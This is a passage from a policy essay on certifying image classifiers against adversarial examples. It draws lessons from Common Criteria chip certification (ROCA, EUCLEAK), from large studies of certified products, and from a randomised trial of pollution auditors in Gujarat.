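Owotogbe and colleagues identify changes in production data, in the deployed model and in the conditions of use as reasons why robustness evidence goes out of date. A contract can turn such reasons into retest triggers. Under RoadSign's decision rule, at least 1,144 of the 2,000 images must survive, so its 1,184 survivors leave 40 images to spare, or 2 percentage points. The certificate might set these terms:

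- A changed hash means that the certificate does not cover the new version until it passes a full audit.
- If a new attack lowers the score of any of the laboratory's public reference models by more than 2 points, the laboratory runs it on RoadSign within 30 days.
- Every six months, the laboratory draws new photographs from cars in service and repeats the audit with its current suite and a few days of adaptive work.
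- Anyone may submit altered images, and the laboratory checks them.

As long as the files don't change, an image that one attack has broken stays broken, so the laboratory only has to try a new attack on the 1,184 survivors. The certificate fails if 41 more break. Retests therefore take much less work than the original audit. The trigger based on reference models would still miss an attack that works only on RoadSign, which is why the six-monthly test needs some adaptive work.

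### ROCA and EUCLEAK

Security chips have a longer certification record than classifiers. Accredited laboratories with access to the chips' internals evaluate them under Common Criteria and report to a public certification body. The laboratories are highly skilled, and the chips do only a few simple things, partly so that examiners can study them thoroughly. Even so, serious flaws have gone undetected through many evaluations.

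In 2017, researchers disclosed a flaw called ROCA in software that the chip maker Infineon supplied for its products. The software generated keys for RSA, an encryption method that is secure only if it is hard to work out which two secret prime numbers were multiplied to produce a public number. Infineon's method chose primes with a special structure, which left an attacker far fewer possibilities to search. According to *ROCA Blaming Infineon Is the Easy Way Out* (2017), an article from the security company RSA, an attacker needed only the public key and some computing time.

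The same article says that the chip and its firmware had a certificate at EAL 5+ (evaluation assurance levels run from 1 to 7). A security module for computers had one at EAL 4+. According to the *ROCA* page of CRoCS, the Czech university group that found the flaw, it was present in certified devices by 2012 at the latest, so certified products had contained it for at least five years. The affected products included about 750,000 Estonian identity cards.

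Entrust (2017) reports that the researchers told Infineon about the flaw in February 2017 and agreed to wait eight months before making it public. Large computer companies used that time to prepare updates. The researchers also released tools that test whether a key is vulnerable, and CERT-EU's *Security Advisory 2017-023* (2017) advised organisations to use them and replace any weak keys and devices.

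EUCLEAK, from 2024, is a closer parallel because the laboratories were looking for the kind of flaw it exploits. It is a side-channel attack, which extracts a secret from physical traces of a computation, such as its timing or electromagnetic signals. Infineon's digital signature software inverted a secret number, and the time this took depended on the number. In *EUCLEAK*, Roche (2024) recorded the electromagnetic signals with a probe near the chip and worked out the signing key.

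The attacker needs the device for a few minutes, then about a day of computation, which Roche thinks more engineering could cut to under an hour. He demonstrated the attack on a YubiKey, a small device for logging in to online services. As far as he knows, it affects every Infineon security chip that runs this software. Because the attack requires expensive equipment and a lot of skill, he advises people to keep using their YubiKeys rather than log in without one.

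Roche estimates that the flaw went unnoticed for 14 years, through about 80 evaluations at the scheme's highest levels. Those evaluations were probably not all independent, since related chips share software and evaluators can reuse earlier results. Even so, specialists with privileged access had many opportunities to find the flaw.

In response, according to heise online's *EUCLEAK*, Germany's Federal Office for Information Security issued three new certificates for Infineon security modules with corrected software and continued to analyse other products. Manufacturers that build certified chips into their own products were expected to inform their customers. Some of those products could be updated, while owners of others might only be able to manage the risk. The article mentions no change in how laboratories search for such flaws.

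### Large studies of certified products

Two famous cases can't show how common such flaws are. For *sec-certs*, Janovsky and colleagues (2024) built software that analyses tens of thousands of documents from Common Criteria and from FIPS 140, the North American standard for encryption products, and matches certified products with a public database of vulnerabilities. They found that certain security requirements are associated with fewer and less severe recorded vulnerabilities on average.

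This is mildly encouraging, but it does not prove that certification made the products safer. Products with demanding certificates may be simpler, or harder for outsiders to obtain and study. A count of recorded vulnerabilities would also have missed the EUCLEAK flaw for 14 years.

The same researchers also traced references among more than 5,000 Common Criteria certificates. They found about a dozen components that at least a tenth of certified products rely on. A flaw in one of them can undermine many certificates, and it may take a long time to work out which ones are affected.

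### What carries over to classifiers

The most important parallel is that expert laboratories with full access can repeatedly miss the same weakness. Repeated evaluations add little if they use the same ideas. Independent researchers also found both flaws, which is a good reason for a certification scheme to let outsiders test certified products and report what they find.

Shared components are a problem for classifiers too, since many developers fine-tune the same published network. An attacker can develop adversarial examples on a public network and try them on a product built from it, much as Roche first studied a different device with a related chip that he could program freely, then used what he learned against the YubiKey. A certification body should therefore record which public network each product started from, so that it can find the affected certificates quickly.

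In other respects, the comparison makes classifiers look more secure than they are. A secure chip is supposed to protect its key from every attacker the evaluation considers, and a flaw like EUCLEAK is an exception that engineers can correct. RoadSign passes its audit even though the laboratory can fool it on 620 of the images it normally classifies correctly, and nobody knows how to remove all of those adversarial examples without losing accuracy. An attack on a classifier is also usually easier to repeat, because it may need only a file and an ordinary computer.

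A developer who runs a classifier online can replace it for every customer within minutes, while a chip in an identity card may stay in use for years. This is a practical advantage, but the replacement is a new network that the old audit does not cover.

### Who chooses and pays the laboratory

Developers usually choose the laboratory and pay its fee. The AI Act similarly lets a developer following Annex VII choose any notified body, but the developer must declare that it has not submitted the same application to another. This prevents it from applying to two bodies at once and keeping the better result, though it can still commission private audits beforehand and discard the unfavorable ones.

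The Act has two exceptions. For biometric systems intended for police, immigration or asylum authorities, a public market surveillance authority acts as the notified body. For certain systems under the Commission's AI Office, the Commission, rather than the developer, appoints a notified body to act on its behalf. The developer still pays that body directly, but the Commission can end the arrangement immediately if the work is inadequate.

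The best evidence on whether such arrangements matter comes from pollution control. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, ran a two-year randomised trial with 473 industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat. Plants there normally chose and paid their own environmental auditors. For 233 plants, the researchers changed the system in four ways:

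1. They assigned each plant an auditor at random.
2. The auditor received a fixed fee from a central fund.
3. Independent engineers repeated a random sample of the measurements.
4. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the usual system, auditors reported that only 7 per cent of plants exceeded the limit for particles in smoke, while independent measurements showed that 59 per cent did. Auditors under the new system were about 80 per cent less likely to report a plant falsely as compliant. The plants also reduced their pollution by a modest amount, about 0.2 standard deviations. Because the trial introduced the changes together, we can't be very confident which of them mattered most.

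A certification scheme for classifiers could copy all four. It could choose the laboratory at random from a list of qualified ones and pay it a fixed fee from a fund that developers contribute to. In a random fifth of audits, a second laboratory could spend a few days attacking the images that the first failed to break. The scheme could also pay a bonus for each image broken, once separate software had confirmed that the change was within the perturbation budget.

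A second laboratory can expose missed adversarial examples only by finding some of them, whereas a second smoke measurement reveals that an auditor reported half the true amount. A random check that finds nothing is therefore weaker evidence of good work than it was in Gujarat. This makes the bonus more important, because it rewards laboratories for continuing to search. Random assignment may also be impractical while only a few laboratories can do adaptive attacks well.

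Laboratories can reply that accreditation and liability already keep them honest. An accreditation body can suspend a laboratory that falsifies results, a client can sue it for negligence, and it would lose business after a public failure. Developers also have good reason to want problems found before a product goes on sale. Owotogbe and colleagues note that breaches of developers' duties under the AI Act can lead to fines of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

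This reply is convincing for fraud, because invented results and missing records leave evidence that an assessor or a court can examine. It is much less convincing for lack of effort. A laboratory that runs a reasonable attack, records it properly and stops early has broken no obvious rule, and a buyer would struggle to prove that a competent team would have found more. The auditors in Gujarat also needed official approval to work, and they still reported false readings. Random checks by a second laboratory would make the existing penalties more effective, because each adversarial example it found would be specific evidence of what the first laboratory had missed.
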